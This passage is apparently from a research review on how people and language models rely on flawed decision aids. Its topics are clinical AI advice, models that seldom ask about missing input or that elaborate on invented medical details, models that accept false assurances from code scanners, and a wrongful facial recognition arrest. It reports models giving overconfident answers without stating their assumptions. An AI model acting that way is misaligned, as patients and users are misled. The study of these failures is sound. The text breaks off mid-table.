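The evidence that ambiguity increases reliance is indirect, because none of the experiments above compared clear and ambiguous versions of the same image. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an aid more when its output is harder to verify. In the tumor experiment, pathologists relied on the model slightly less when they had been confident in their own unaided estimate. The prescribing study did not test ambiguity. Longer drug lists made no difference there, but the drug reference had a definite answer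 for each item, and no such reference exists for a faint shadow on a scan.

It may be sensible for a doctor to rely on an aid for an unclear image if the aid reads such images better than she does. But a blur that hides a fracture from her may also hide it from the software. Doctors are also poor judges of when they need help. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), ECG readers' confidence had little relation to their accuracy.

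Experience offers some protection. The very experienced radiologists scored 37 points lower with a wrong suggestion than with a correct one, while the inexperienced scored 60 points lower. Among the pathology staff, those with more than 15 years in the field relied on the AI about 0.18 less, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those with under five years, according to the team's statistical model. That measure covers reliance on both correct and wrong advice, so lower reliance is not always an advantage.

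Experience does not protect clinicians when the evidence is false. If a senior radiologist opens the wrong patient's scan, even an expert reading will describe the wrong patient.

Doctors' own skills may also fade after they start working with AI. Sánchez reviews a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Before their clinics introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the examinations they performed without the AI. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the drop.

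### Judging before seeing the advice

A simple remedy is for the software to hide the aid's answer until the doctor has entered a provisional diagnosis, then show it and let her revise. She has to examine the evidence without knowing what the aid concluded, and any disagreement is then easy to see. Some of the Allegheny hotline's workers followed a similar order.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of showing an AI's answers to 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's answers from the start, and others only after giving their own. Those who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely changed their minds when it disagreed with them. Judging first did not take longer, although the researchers had expected it to.

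The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so disregarding it reduced their accuracy. But the radiologists who saw its answers at once were only slightly more accurate than those who judged first, because they also copied its mistakes, though seldom for findings that threatened the animal's life. Those who judged first were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, so they made less use of disagreement as a warning sign.

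*From Evidence to Decision* (2024), summarizing earlier experiments, reports that people rely less on wrong AI advice if they make their own judgment before seeing it, but that experts who do this use the AI's advice less even when the AI is more accurate than they are.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomized trial in which 70 US doctors saw the opinion of a customized version of GPT-4 either before or after judging difficult written cases themselves. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who judged first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion. The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which would most directly affect a patient, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher. Judging first took about a minute longer per case,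 or a minute and a half after the researchers excluded doctors who had not followed the instructions.

Nobody planted errors in that trial, and the AI alone scored higher than either group of doctors. The trial therefore measured the disadvantage of judging before seeing the AI's advice when that advice is good, and had little chance of showing a benefit.

Everett and colleagues also noticed a flaw in their setup. Doctors who judged first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyze the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that the answers influenced its analysis. A doctor could then mistake the AI's agreement for an independent second opinion. To avoid this, the software would have to generate the AI's analysis before giving it the doctor's answers.

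Whether judging first improves accuracy depends on *e*, the share of disagreements between doctor and aid in which the aid is wrong. If judging first lowers the chance that a doctor switches to the aid's answer by *a* when the aid is right and by *b* when it is wrong, then accuracy on yes-or-no questions rises only if *eb* > (1 − *e*)*a*. For example, if the aid is right in three out of four disagreements, *b* must be more than three times *a*. Judging first is therefore most likely to help where *e* is high, such as on noisy recordings or with software that is new to a hospital's patients. Patients may prefer it regardless. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found that people's dislike of AI-assisted diagnosis disappeared when the doctor formed an opinion first.

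### When good advice outweighs bad

Correct advice has well-established benefits for some tasks. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish breast screening trial of about 106,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds, which would indicate missed cancers, were no more common with AI. In a trial of bowel examinations, doctors found a precancerous growth in 55% of patients with AI, compared with 40% without it.

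The results are weaker for open-ended diagnosis. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking may explain the contrast. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on a scan in moments, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much of the same reasoning as making one. The trial did not test that explanation.

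Two of the studies above included unaided decisions, so they allow the same rough break-even calculation as for Skitka's students. If correct advice adds *g* points and wrong advice subtracts *l* points, the aid breaks even when it is wrong in *g*/(*g* + *l*) of cases.

| Outcome | Gain from correct advice | Loss from wrong advice | Aid breaks even when wrong in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an ECG correctly (Tsai and colleagues) | 15 points | 9 points | 62% of cases |
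| Catching a dangerous prescription (Lyell and colleagues) | 41 points | 29 points | 59% of cases |
| Not withholding a safe drug (Lyell and colleagues) | 2 points | 57 points | 4% of cases |

If people relied on the aid equally whatever its error rate, ECG software would be well worth having for the average trace, since its readings of atrial fibrillation or flutter were wrong 9% of the time in Sweden and its readings of atrial fibrillation were wrong 19% of the time in the older hospital study. The break-even point for ECGs is high because the doctors in Tsai's trial had a lot of room to improve and resisted many wrong readings. Prescribing alerts can help catch dangerous drugs even if they often fail, but they have to be right almost every time to avoid depriving patients of safe ones. The 2-point gain in the last row was not statistically significant, so the true break-even point could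 be even lower. Hospitals also have to weigh errors by the harm they do, because a missed lethal dose is much worse than a needless change of drug.

A hospital may not know how often its decision aid is wrong. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors cannot work out these rates from individual alerts, so the hospital has to measure them from its own records.

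## Language models given incomplete or false information

A sepsis model can only return a score based on whatever the hospital's records contain, but a language model writes text, so it can also report that information is missing or looks wrong. If language models did this reliably, they would catch some bad input before it misled a person who could not have caught it.

### Four ways to respond

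Suppose a doctor asks a language model for the dose of the antibiotic in the first section's example. The model can respond to a fault in her message in four ways:

- It can ask for more, for example by requesting the latest kidney test and its date.
- It can decline to answer, which researchers call abstention, by replying that it cannot recommend a dose without that test.
- It can flag a problem, such as a message that describes the kidneys as normal and an attached report that describes them as failing, and leave the doctor to resolve it.
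- It can answer as if the input were sound, perhaps by assuming normal kidneys and giving the standard dose.

It makes sense for a model to ask for missing information when the user can supply it, and to decline to answer when nobody can. Answering anyway can also be reasonable, since the missing detail may make no difference, and a model that questioned every message would waste the time of people whose messages were complete. But unless the model states its assumption, a doctor cannot tell whether the dose it recommends is based on a test result or a guess.

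### How often models ask

Language models seldom ask for missing information in ordinary use. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, analyzed 5,000 real messages to a commercial AI assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information. The seven models they tested, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked a question in response to fewer than 11% of the incomplete messages, and larger models were not clearly better.

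The team blames the low rate of clarifying questions on training that rewards a direct answer to a single message. To test a remedy, they removed details from complete messages, so that a request for a five-point summary of an article's economic implications became "Help me work on this article". They then trained Qwen3.5-27B, rewarding each question for the missing details it recovered and for how much it improved the eventual answer. The trained model asked for missing information on more than 88% of the vague messages, without asking too often about complete ones. The low rate in ordinary use therefore comes at least partly from how models are trained, and developers could raise it.

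Models can also detect a problem without acting on it. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models could identify ambiguous questions when prompted to, but they rarely responded to them with a clarifying question. Clarifying questions were even rarer when the prompt also included retrieved documents, whether or not the user's question was ambiguous. Connecting a model to a hospital's records might therefore make it less likely to request information that the records leave out.

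How models handle missing information also depends on the setup. *PSEBench* (2026) gave models reports of patient safety events and an explicit option to ask questions. A needed fact was missing from 1,362 of the reports. GPT-5.5 and models from the Claude and Gemini families averaged about one question per incomplete report, while three models specialized for medicine almost never asked any. Llama-3.1-8B asked at least four questions about most of the incomplete reports but seldom recovered the missing fact.

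That last result shows why counting a model's questions is not enough. *LexPilot* (2026), a test based on Chinese civil law consultations, instructed models to ask about missing details and gave them two attempts. In 26% of consultations, even the best model, Claude Opus 5, asked no question that was both relevant and answerable from the facts of the case.

### Declining to answer and flagging conflicts

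The main benchmark for testing whether models decline to answer when they should is AbstentionBench, published in 2025. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), which used 8,220 of its prompts, lists six reasons why a question may have no proper answer. The question may leave out a necessary fact, have more than one reading, rest on a false premise, ask for something nobody knows, be a matter of opinion, or have an answer that has changed since the model was trained. About 45% of the prompts were unanswerable. The rest were answerable, so that a model could not score well by declining everything. According to *EARS* (2026), AbstentionBench showed that even strong reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often answer when they should decline.

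Longer reasoning may be part of the problem. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that training models to reason more efficiently made them better at declining underspecified tasks. The paper counted a reply as declining if the model corrected a false premise and then answered the corrected question, which is closer to flagging the error. Abstention rates from different studies may therefore count different kinds of replies.

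When software searches a collection of documents and puts the most relevant passages into a model's prompt, those passages can contradict each other. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites an earlier finding that searches returned contradictory evidence for 25% of open-domain questions, even when the question was clear. It also cites a 2024 benchmark in which leading models often ignored such conflicts and gave overconfident answers.

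Some systems warn users about conflicting information separately from the answer. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes one for organizations that keep several years' versions of the same policy or report. When someone adds a document, a model compares it with similar passages already on file, and the system prompts the user to resolve any contradiction. The system checks again when it retrieves passages for an answer and shows a warning if they conflict. These checks protect against an outdated document only while the newer version is also on file, because they work by comparing documents.

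### What people leave out when they describe symptoms

In most of these tests, researchers removed the missing details themselves, but Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied what people leave out on their own in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. In late 2024, the Oxford-led team gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios about everyday medical problems. Participants had to choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they thought relevant. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the researchers planted no errors in the chatbots' advice. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites.

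The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the full text named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant then named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

People using a chatbot were significantly worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition. They chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group, while the models given the full text averaged 56%.

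Part of the loss came from what people typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the team read, the first message gave only some of the information needed to identify the condition. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to the model's questions. The scenarios included irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history, so people had to judge which facts to pass on. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited the model's possible replies. One person seems to have withheld information on purpose to check the model's suggestions against it later, which is a reasonable form of verification but gives the model less information.

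A larger part of the loss came after the model had named a relevant condition. The models named one in about 69% of conversations on average, but participants included one in their final answers at most half as often. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions participants listed, 39% were right, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

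In the trial, accuracy fell by about 26 points between the full text and the conversation, and by at least 34 more between the conversation and the person's answer. The trial therefore does not support the reading by Zhang and colleagues, who cite it as showing that accuracy falls from 94.9% to 34.5% when symptoms are underspecified. Even the first 26 points were not all due to missing input, because the models also responded inconsistently. When two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

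Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they had difficulty with different scenarios. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark also used a simulated user that revealed a missing detail whenever the model asked about it. Real users may not know the detail or may misunderstand the question, so training a model to ask could help them less than the benchmark suggests.

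The models in the trial are now two years old, but newer ones still answer some incomplete medical messages with too much confidence. For *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and collected replies from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Four AI judges and three doctors, including Afrasyab, rated a sample of 50 replies. The AI judges rated 24% of them overconfident on average, while the doctors, by majority verdict, rated 46% overconfident.

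The deletions were crude, and 14 of the 33 shortened messages in that sample still contained enough information for an answer. But the doctors were no more lenient about the 28 replies to clinical questions that had lost relevant information, and judged half of those replies overconfident. Benchmarks that rely on AI judges may therefore make models look more careful than experts would find them. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product launched in January 2026, may also fail to direct people to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases.

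### Invented medical details

A model can in principle notice that information is missing, but false input looks complete, so the model has to recognize that something in it cannot be right. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested this with 300 fictional cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. They counted a failure whenever a model elaborated on the invention, for example by explaining a disease that does not exist. Unlike in a planted-error study, the researchers put the error in the input and let the model produce its own output. No person had to act on that output, so the results show how models handle false information, not how people rely on them.

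The six models failed in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. Making the models produce their most probable wording, with no random variation, did not help significantly, but adding a warning to the prompt did. The warning was a single line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. It lowered the average failure rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, from 53% to 23%.

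In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a newer model, GPT-5, which adopted or elaborated on the invented information 65% of the time without a warning and less than 8% of the time with one. Adding the one-line warning changed the rate much more than switching to the newer model did. To learn how its software handles false input, a hospital therefore has to test it with the vendor's actual instructions.

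Every case contained an invented detail, so these figures do not measure how often the warning makes a model question something true. That matters if false details are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 notes contain one, and a warned model catches nine of them but also questions 3% of the accurate notes. It then raises about 30 false alarms for every nine correct ones, and doctors may start to ignore all of them.

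The failure rate also counts every elaboration equally. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) object to this in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, a study of five models' answers to orthodontic questions, 45 of which named things that do not exist. A clinician who acts on an invented treatment protocol may harm a patient, while an invented citation mostly wastes time.

A model can probably detect an invented disease more easily than most false entries in a real record. It can recognize that the disease's name is unfamiliar, but a potassium level from another patient's blood has a familiar name and an ordinary value. ClashEval, an earlier benchmark, found that models replaced their own correct answer with incorrect retrieved content more than 60% of the time, and did so less often when the error was less plausible. A general warning that the information may be wrong therefore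 probably does little to help a model identify a plausible error.

### When a scanning tool vouches for unsafe code

Language models also act on the output of other software. Programmers use them to look for security flaws, often giving them notes from a static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested what models do when those notes are false.

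One study used pairs of C or C++ functions, one with a real flaw and the other with that flaw repaired. A model had to judge each version safe or vulnerable. Some of the flawed versions came with a false assurance that the missing safety check was present, and some of the repaired versions came with a false alarm that the new check was missing. The model could have refuted either claim by reading the code it was given. In effect, this was a planted-error study in which a language model took the place of the person and the analyser served as the decision aid.

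Liu and Gao tested eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot, including recent models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen3.7-max, but none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. True notes barely improved accuracy in the two configurations tested for this. Compared with true notes about the same lines, false assurances lowered the share of flaws that DeepSeek's chat model found from 75% to 64%, and cut detection by 19 percentage points for both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. False alarms did not significantly lower any model's accuracy, and they raised the DeepSeek chat model's accuracy on repaired code from 67% to 79%.

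Liu and Gao attribute the difference to how models respond to each claim. A model told that a check is missing looks at the line, finds the check and dismisses the alarm, but a model told that the check is present tends to repeat the claim without looking. The DeepSeek chat model disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers and false assurances in only 28%.

Liu and Gao tested whether false assurances are harder to refute than false alarms by asking the DeepSeek model to verify each claim separately. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so most of the earlier gap came from not checking. Difficulty may still explain some of it, because showing that a check is absent takes more reading than finding one. Among 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false assurance for 36 of the flawed versions and every false alarm for 48 of the repaired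 ones.

In the same test, the model also rejected 45% of the true warnings. An analyser whose warnings are usually right could therefore lose much of its value in such a system, though seeing true warnings did not make the model's final verdicts worse.

Kimi K2.6 did not behave this way. It called most functions vulnerable whatever the notes claimed, and neither kind of false note changed its verdicts. To avoid mistaking this tendency for independence from the notes, Liu and Gao measured how far a false note moved verdicts towards its claim, compared with true notes about the same lines. They fixed this measure and their prediction before testing seven more models. False assurances moved those models' verdicts towards "safe" by 11 points on average, but false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 6 points.

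### Which remedies worked

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. The table shows the two most promising and the accuracy of each on flawed functions that came with false assurances.

| Remedy and model | Code used for the test | Ordinary notes | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword assurances as claims to verify (DeepSeek chat) | The set used to choose the remedy | 64% | 82% |
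| Reword assurances as claims to verify (DeepSeek chat) | New code | 38% | 45% (not significant) |
| Check each claim in a separate step and show the refuted ones (DeepSeek chat) | New code | 54% | 66% |
| Check each claim in a separate step and show the refuted ones (Qwen-plus) | New code | 78% | 84% (not significant) |

Liu and Gao's reworded prompt seemed excellent on the code they used to choose it but failed on other code, and they deserve credit for publishing that failure. Testing several prompts on the same cases and reporting the best one tends to overstate its benefit.

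Checking claims in a separate step worked better. One call to the model compares each note with the code, and a second call makes the judgment with any refuted notes marked as contradicted. For the DeepSeek model, this did not reduce accuracy when the notes were true. The method doubles the number of calls, and there is only weak evidence that it works for a second model.

Some simpler remedies failed. Printing the relevant line of code beside a false assurance did not help, even though the line contradicted it. Removing all assurances did not help either, and it lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were true. Having the model judge the code before seeing the notes did little against false assurances, though it made true notes more useful. Results were similarly mixed for people who judge first, as described in the previous section.

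A one-line warning worked for Omar and colleagues while instructions failed in Liu and Gao's study, most likely because the two tasks require different amounts of work. A model can reject an invented disease from what it already knows, but it can refute a false assurance about code only by rereading the code, which an instruction does not guarantee it will do. If this explanation is right, warnings will help least with false input that only a source document can expose. A separate check also needs a source. Liu and Gao's models had the code, but a model that reads Monday's kidney test has nothing to compare it with.

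### Errors that enter the record

A model's output often becomes input for another person or model. If a model drafts a note after a hospital visit and the doctor signs it, a mistake in the draft becomes part of the patient's record. The next doctor or model to use the record treats the mistake as something a doctor observed.

The measured error rate in clinical notes written by language models depends on what counts as an error. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) cites an evaluation that found hallucination rates of 15% to 35% in such notes, but objects that strict counts treat ordinary medical inference as fabrication. For example, a model might write "high blood pressure" for a patient who mentioned only taking a blood pressure drug. The objection is a fair criticism of the counts, but even a reasonable inference can be a problem for later readers, because the note presents it as a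 fact and they cannot see its basis. In this example, they could not tell that the patient might be taking the drug for migraine instead.

A Mount Sinai team, with Omar as lead author, inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real discharge summaries, as HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) describes. One recommendation was for a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to "drink cold milk". According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, language models could repeat such claims as if they were true. Larger models tended to be less susceptible, though *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* notes exceptions.

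Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that models accepted false claims more readily when the claims read like a doctor's writing than when they came from social media. Giving more weight to doctors' notes is usually sensible, but a model that drafts notes also writes like a doctor, so later models are more likely to accept its mistakes.

Later readers may not catch the error either. *MedFabric* (2026) argues that published tests overstate how well anyone can detect fabricated medical statements. In some tests, people wrote the true statements and models wrote the false ones, so a detector could separate them by style. Some tests also supplied the correct source text for comparison. A reader of an old note has neither advantage. The doctors in Pakistan from the previous section did worse with flawed advice from ChatGPT even though they had the complete case, and a doctor reading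 an old note may have only the note.

These studies measured separate steps with different texts and models, so multiplying their rates would not give the share of errors that reach a patient.

Repetition can make a copied error look better supported than it is. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, modeled people who judge a news story one after another. Each person sees the same AI verdict and the judgments of everyone before them. Let *α* be the accuracy of the AI and *q* the accuracy of one person's own impression. The AI's verdict is then worth as much evidence as *k* personal impressions, where

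*k* = log(*α*/(1 − *α*)) ÷ log(*q*/(1 − *q*)).

If *k* is at least 1, a person who weighs the evidence correctly follows the AI whatever her own impression. Her judgment then adds no information, so the next person does the same. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and people are right 70% of the time, which gives a *k* of about 1.6. If ten people in a row agree with the AI, the odds that they are right are still only 4 to 1. An outsider who mistook their answers for ten independent judgments would put the odds at nearly 4,800 to 1.

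Real people followed the AI less closely than this. In data from an earlier experiment, the average person gave the AI's verdict less weight than her own impression but about as much as three to six earlier judgments, while a minority followed the AI immediately. In simulations, giving different people different AI signals kept the group's judgments more informative. Medical notes differ from news ratings, but a reader who sees the same diagnosis in five successive notes similarly may not know how many people examined the patient. Marking copied and AI-written statements in the record, with links to their sources, would let the reader find out.

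### Whether fluent answers hide doubt

A common worry is that language models write fluently without mentioning doubts about their input that they could have expressed, and that people rely on their answers more as a result.

Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 six business scenarios in which two things rose or fell together but the data could not show that one caused the other. The models pointed out this limitation in 92% to 100% of their answers when the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, but in 7% to 18% when it asked for practical advice based on the same data. A manager seeking advice on how to act is therefore much less likely to see the warning than an academic scrutinizing the data.

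When asked to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships, the models became cautious again in 71% to 100% of cases. A manager would have to be aware of the causal problem already to make this request, so it is more useful to a software designer, who can build it in. Every scenario had inadequate evidence, so the experiment does not show whether the request would also make the models needlessly cautious about good evidence.

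Displaying a model's confidence may not reveal that a question has no proper answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that uncertainty about an answer does not identify such questions, and that detecting them requires a different signal. This held for five models with up to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading models.

The claim about people has less evidence behind it, and *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* does not test it. The study's 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Failures on simple diagrams lowered bids by only one or two cents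 more than failures on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

The participants could see each failure by comparing the diagram with the sketch it was meant to match. A dose based on an old blood test cannot be checked this way. The experiment also did not vary how fluent the tool was or whether it expressed doubt. It therefore shows that people respond to visible errors, but does not show how they respond to uncertainty that is hidden from them.

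The response was also rather weak. Bids were only six cents lower after five errors than after one, although the chance to use the tool was worth 20 cents less ($0.25 instead of $0.45) to someone who expected the same failure rate to continue. But people had to write their own prompts, so some may have doubted their own ability as much as the tool's.

Other evidence that wording affects people is suggestive. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot that people had seen fail talked far fewer of them out of a correct answer when it gave no reasons than when it gave them, but the chatbot had been instructed to persuade. In Bean and colleagues' trial, one participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". A proper test would give people the same wrong answer, based on the same faulty input, and vary only whether the answer mentions the fault.

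## Facial recognition searches with poor photographs

Some decision aids come with warnings about their limits. In March 2019, Detroit police received a facial recognition report that named Robert Williams as a possible watch thief. It included a warning, partly in red ink, that it was only a lead. Ten months later, police arrested Williams for the theft, which he had not committed. His arrest was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to follow a false facial recognition match, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

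ACLU lawyers helped represent Williams when he sued, and the lawsuit produced an unusually full account of the search. Much of that account comes from his complaint and from expert witnesses his lawyers hired. The city settled without admitting liability.

### From a camera to a suspect

A search starts with a probe image, which is a still image of an unknown person. According to *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2023), the software then finds the face, resizes it and converts it into a template, a set of numbers describing its features. It compares this template with those of all the photos in a database, gives each comparison a similarity score, and lists the photos from highest score to lowest. An analyst looks through these candidates and may choose one as a lead for a detective to investigate.

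A police department can set the software to show only candidates who score above a threshold, which sometimes means it shows nobody. It can also have the software return a fixed number of candidates, however low they score. NIST (2021), the US standards institute, calls searches without a threshold "investigation".

Police cannot tell from a list of fixed length that the right person is absent. Suppose they run 100 searches, and the culprit's photo is in the database for only 50. Even a perfect program would produce 50 lists containing only innocent people. King quotes NIST as putting the false positive rate of systems that return such lists at 100%, because a search for someone who is not in the database still yields candidates.

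The candidates that a search returns can look very much like the culprit. The Michigan database held about 49 million photos in 2019, and each program that the state police used returned either 243 candidates or none. A list of 243 held the closest matches in the database, about one of every 200,000 photos.

### What a poor image does

King uses the number of pixels between the eyes as a measure of how much detail a face image contains.

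| Image | Pixels between the eyes |
|---|---|
| Mugshots in a NIST test (average) | 113 |
| Visa photos in a NIST test (average) | 69 |
| Webcam pictures in a NIST test (average) | 38 |
| Least that some vendors told King they could process reliably | 35 |
| Probe image in the Williams case (King's estimate) | 17–20 |

When a face is too small, the software enlarges it by estimating new pixels from their neighbors, which adds no information about the real face. As resolution falls, the scores of true matches drop towards those of strangers, so a low score no longer shows that a candidate is the wrong person. Shadows, hats and an angled head also hide features the program uses, and King reports that these problems do more damage when they occur together.

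Investigators sometimes edit or replace a poor image to get a result. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts, researchers at Georgetown University found police pasting parts of other faces onto suspects' images and running sketches through the software. New York police had also substituted photos of celebrities, including the actor Woody Harrelson, for images that were too grainy. When an image has been edited or substituted in these ways, the program searches partly or wholly for someone else's features.

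Official tests mostly use much better photographs. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported in 2023 that Idemia's program correctly matched 99.88% of faces in a test with 12 million mugshots. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) says its latest program made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 version in a test with visa and border photos.

For a 2018 report, NIST also ran searches with poor webcam images, but left recognition of people in video to a separate evaluation. Even the webcam faces in King's comparison had about twice as many pixels between the eyes as the Williams image, and he knew of no large-scale test with faces as small as the one in that image. A score of 99.88% on mugshots is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a search like the one in Detroit would be.

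Better photos would not remove every error. King cites a 2019 NIST study in which false positive rates often differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, and in his own research he found more false positives for people with darker skin. The NIST study used high-quality photographs, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in the Williams case. By the test in the first section, the disparity between groups is a fault in the model, and a blurred image adds a fault in the input.

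### The search that found Robert Williams

On October 2, 2018, a man in a baseball cap took five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The store's cameras filmed him from above in poor light. Five months later, a detective asked for a facial recognition search, and an analyst at the Michigan State Police cropped one of three stills and ran it through three systems.

| System | Result |
|---|---|
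| Rank One program from about 2018, state database | 243 candidates, with an expired license photo of Williams in ninth place |
| NEC program from about 2011, same database | 243 candidates, none of them Williams |
| FBI system | No candidates |

The second and third results are weak evidence that Williams was innocent. King thought the NEC program was probably too old to handle such an image, and the FBI's database may not have included Williams. A better warning sign was that neither program listed his current license photo, which was also in the state database.

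The analyst chose Williams from the 486 candidates by eye. She recorded the image quality as "poor" and noted that eight features, including the hairline, ears, eyebrows and chin, were obstructed or not visible. A supervisor approved her choice four minutes after receiving it. According to the complaint, the report sent to Detroit included neither the similarity score nor the other candidates. The detective therefore saw one name, without the evidence that would have shown how uncertain the match was.

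A salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but the store's staff never took part in a line-up. Instead, detectives showed six photos to a security contractor who had only watched the footage. They had already told her about the facial recognition match. She compared the photos with a still from the video and, after seven minutes, picked Williams.

In the warrant request, the detective called the search result a "hit" and reported the contractor's choice. The complaint alleges that the request did not disclose that the contractor was not an eyewitness, that the image was poor, or that the match was to an expired license. A magistrate issued the warrant. In January 2020, police arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two daughters and held him for about 30 hours. According to the complaint, he was driving home from work outside Detroit at the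 time of the theft, but nobody had checked where he was. Three days after his release, the detective concluded that Williams was not the man in the video, and the charges were later dropped.

### Why the line-up seemed to confirm the match

The contractor knew of the thief only from the footage that the software had searched, so her choice was not independent evidence, although it appeared to be. The mistake was therefore a common-cause error, and would have been one even if the detectives had run the line-up perfectly.

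The line-up could also have misled a real eyewitness. Kovera (2023), in *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues*, explains that people tend to pick the face that best matches their image of the culprit. If software found the suspect by searching millions of photos for someone who looks like the culprit, and detectives took the other five photos from a file, the suspect is likely to be the best match even if he is innocent.

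In an experiment that Kovera describes, people compared a live person with ten photographs. 66.9% picked the person's photo when it was among the ten, and 37.8% picked someone else's when it was not. A witness's pick multiplies the odds that a suspect is guilty by *h*/*m*, where *h* is the chance that the witness picks a guilty suspect and *m* is the chance that she picks an innocent one.

If the wrong picks are spread evenly over ten faces, *m* is about 3.8%, and a pick multiplies the odds of guilt by nearly 18. If an innocent lookalike attracts all the wrong picks, *m* is 37.8%, and a pick multiplies the odds by less than 2. Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, guessed that facial recognition used alone would misidentify people 96% of the time. If the probability of guilt before the line-up is therefore 4%, a pick raises it to about 42% in the first case but only about 7% in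 the second. The second case is extreme, because some witnesses would still choose another face, but it shows that a confident identification from a line-up can have hardly any value as evidence.

The lookalike effect may have been weaker for Williams than Kovera suggests, because the line-up used his current license photo, which neither program had listed as a close match. Telling the contractor about the match may have done more harm. In another experiment that Kovera cites, students who had seen a staged act of vandalism viewed a line-up without the culprit. When the instructions implied that he was there, 78% picked someone, compared with 33% when the instructions said he might not be.

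### How a stated match changes what people see

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured the effect of a stated match more directly. They recruited 376 volunteers and analyzed the answers of 343, who each judged 12 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale. Some saw only the faces. Others also saw a label of "same person" or "different people", supposedly from a computer or another person. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the other, so the labels were correct half the time.

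| Label | Different people judged the same | Same person judged the same |
|---|---|---|
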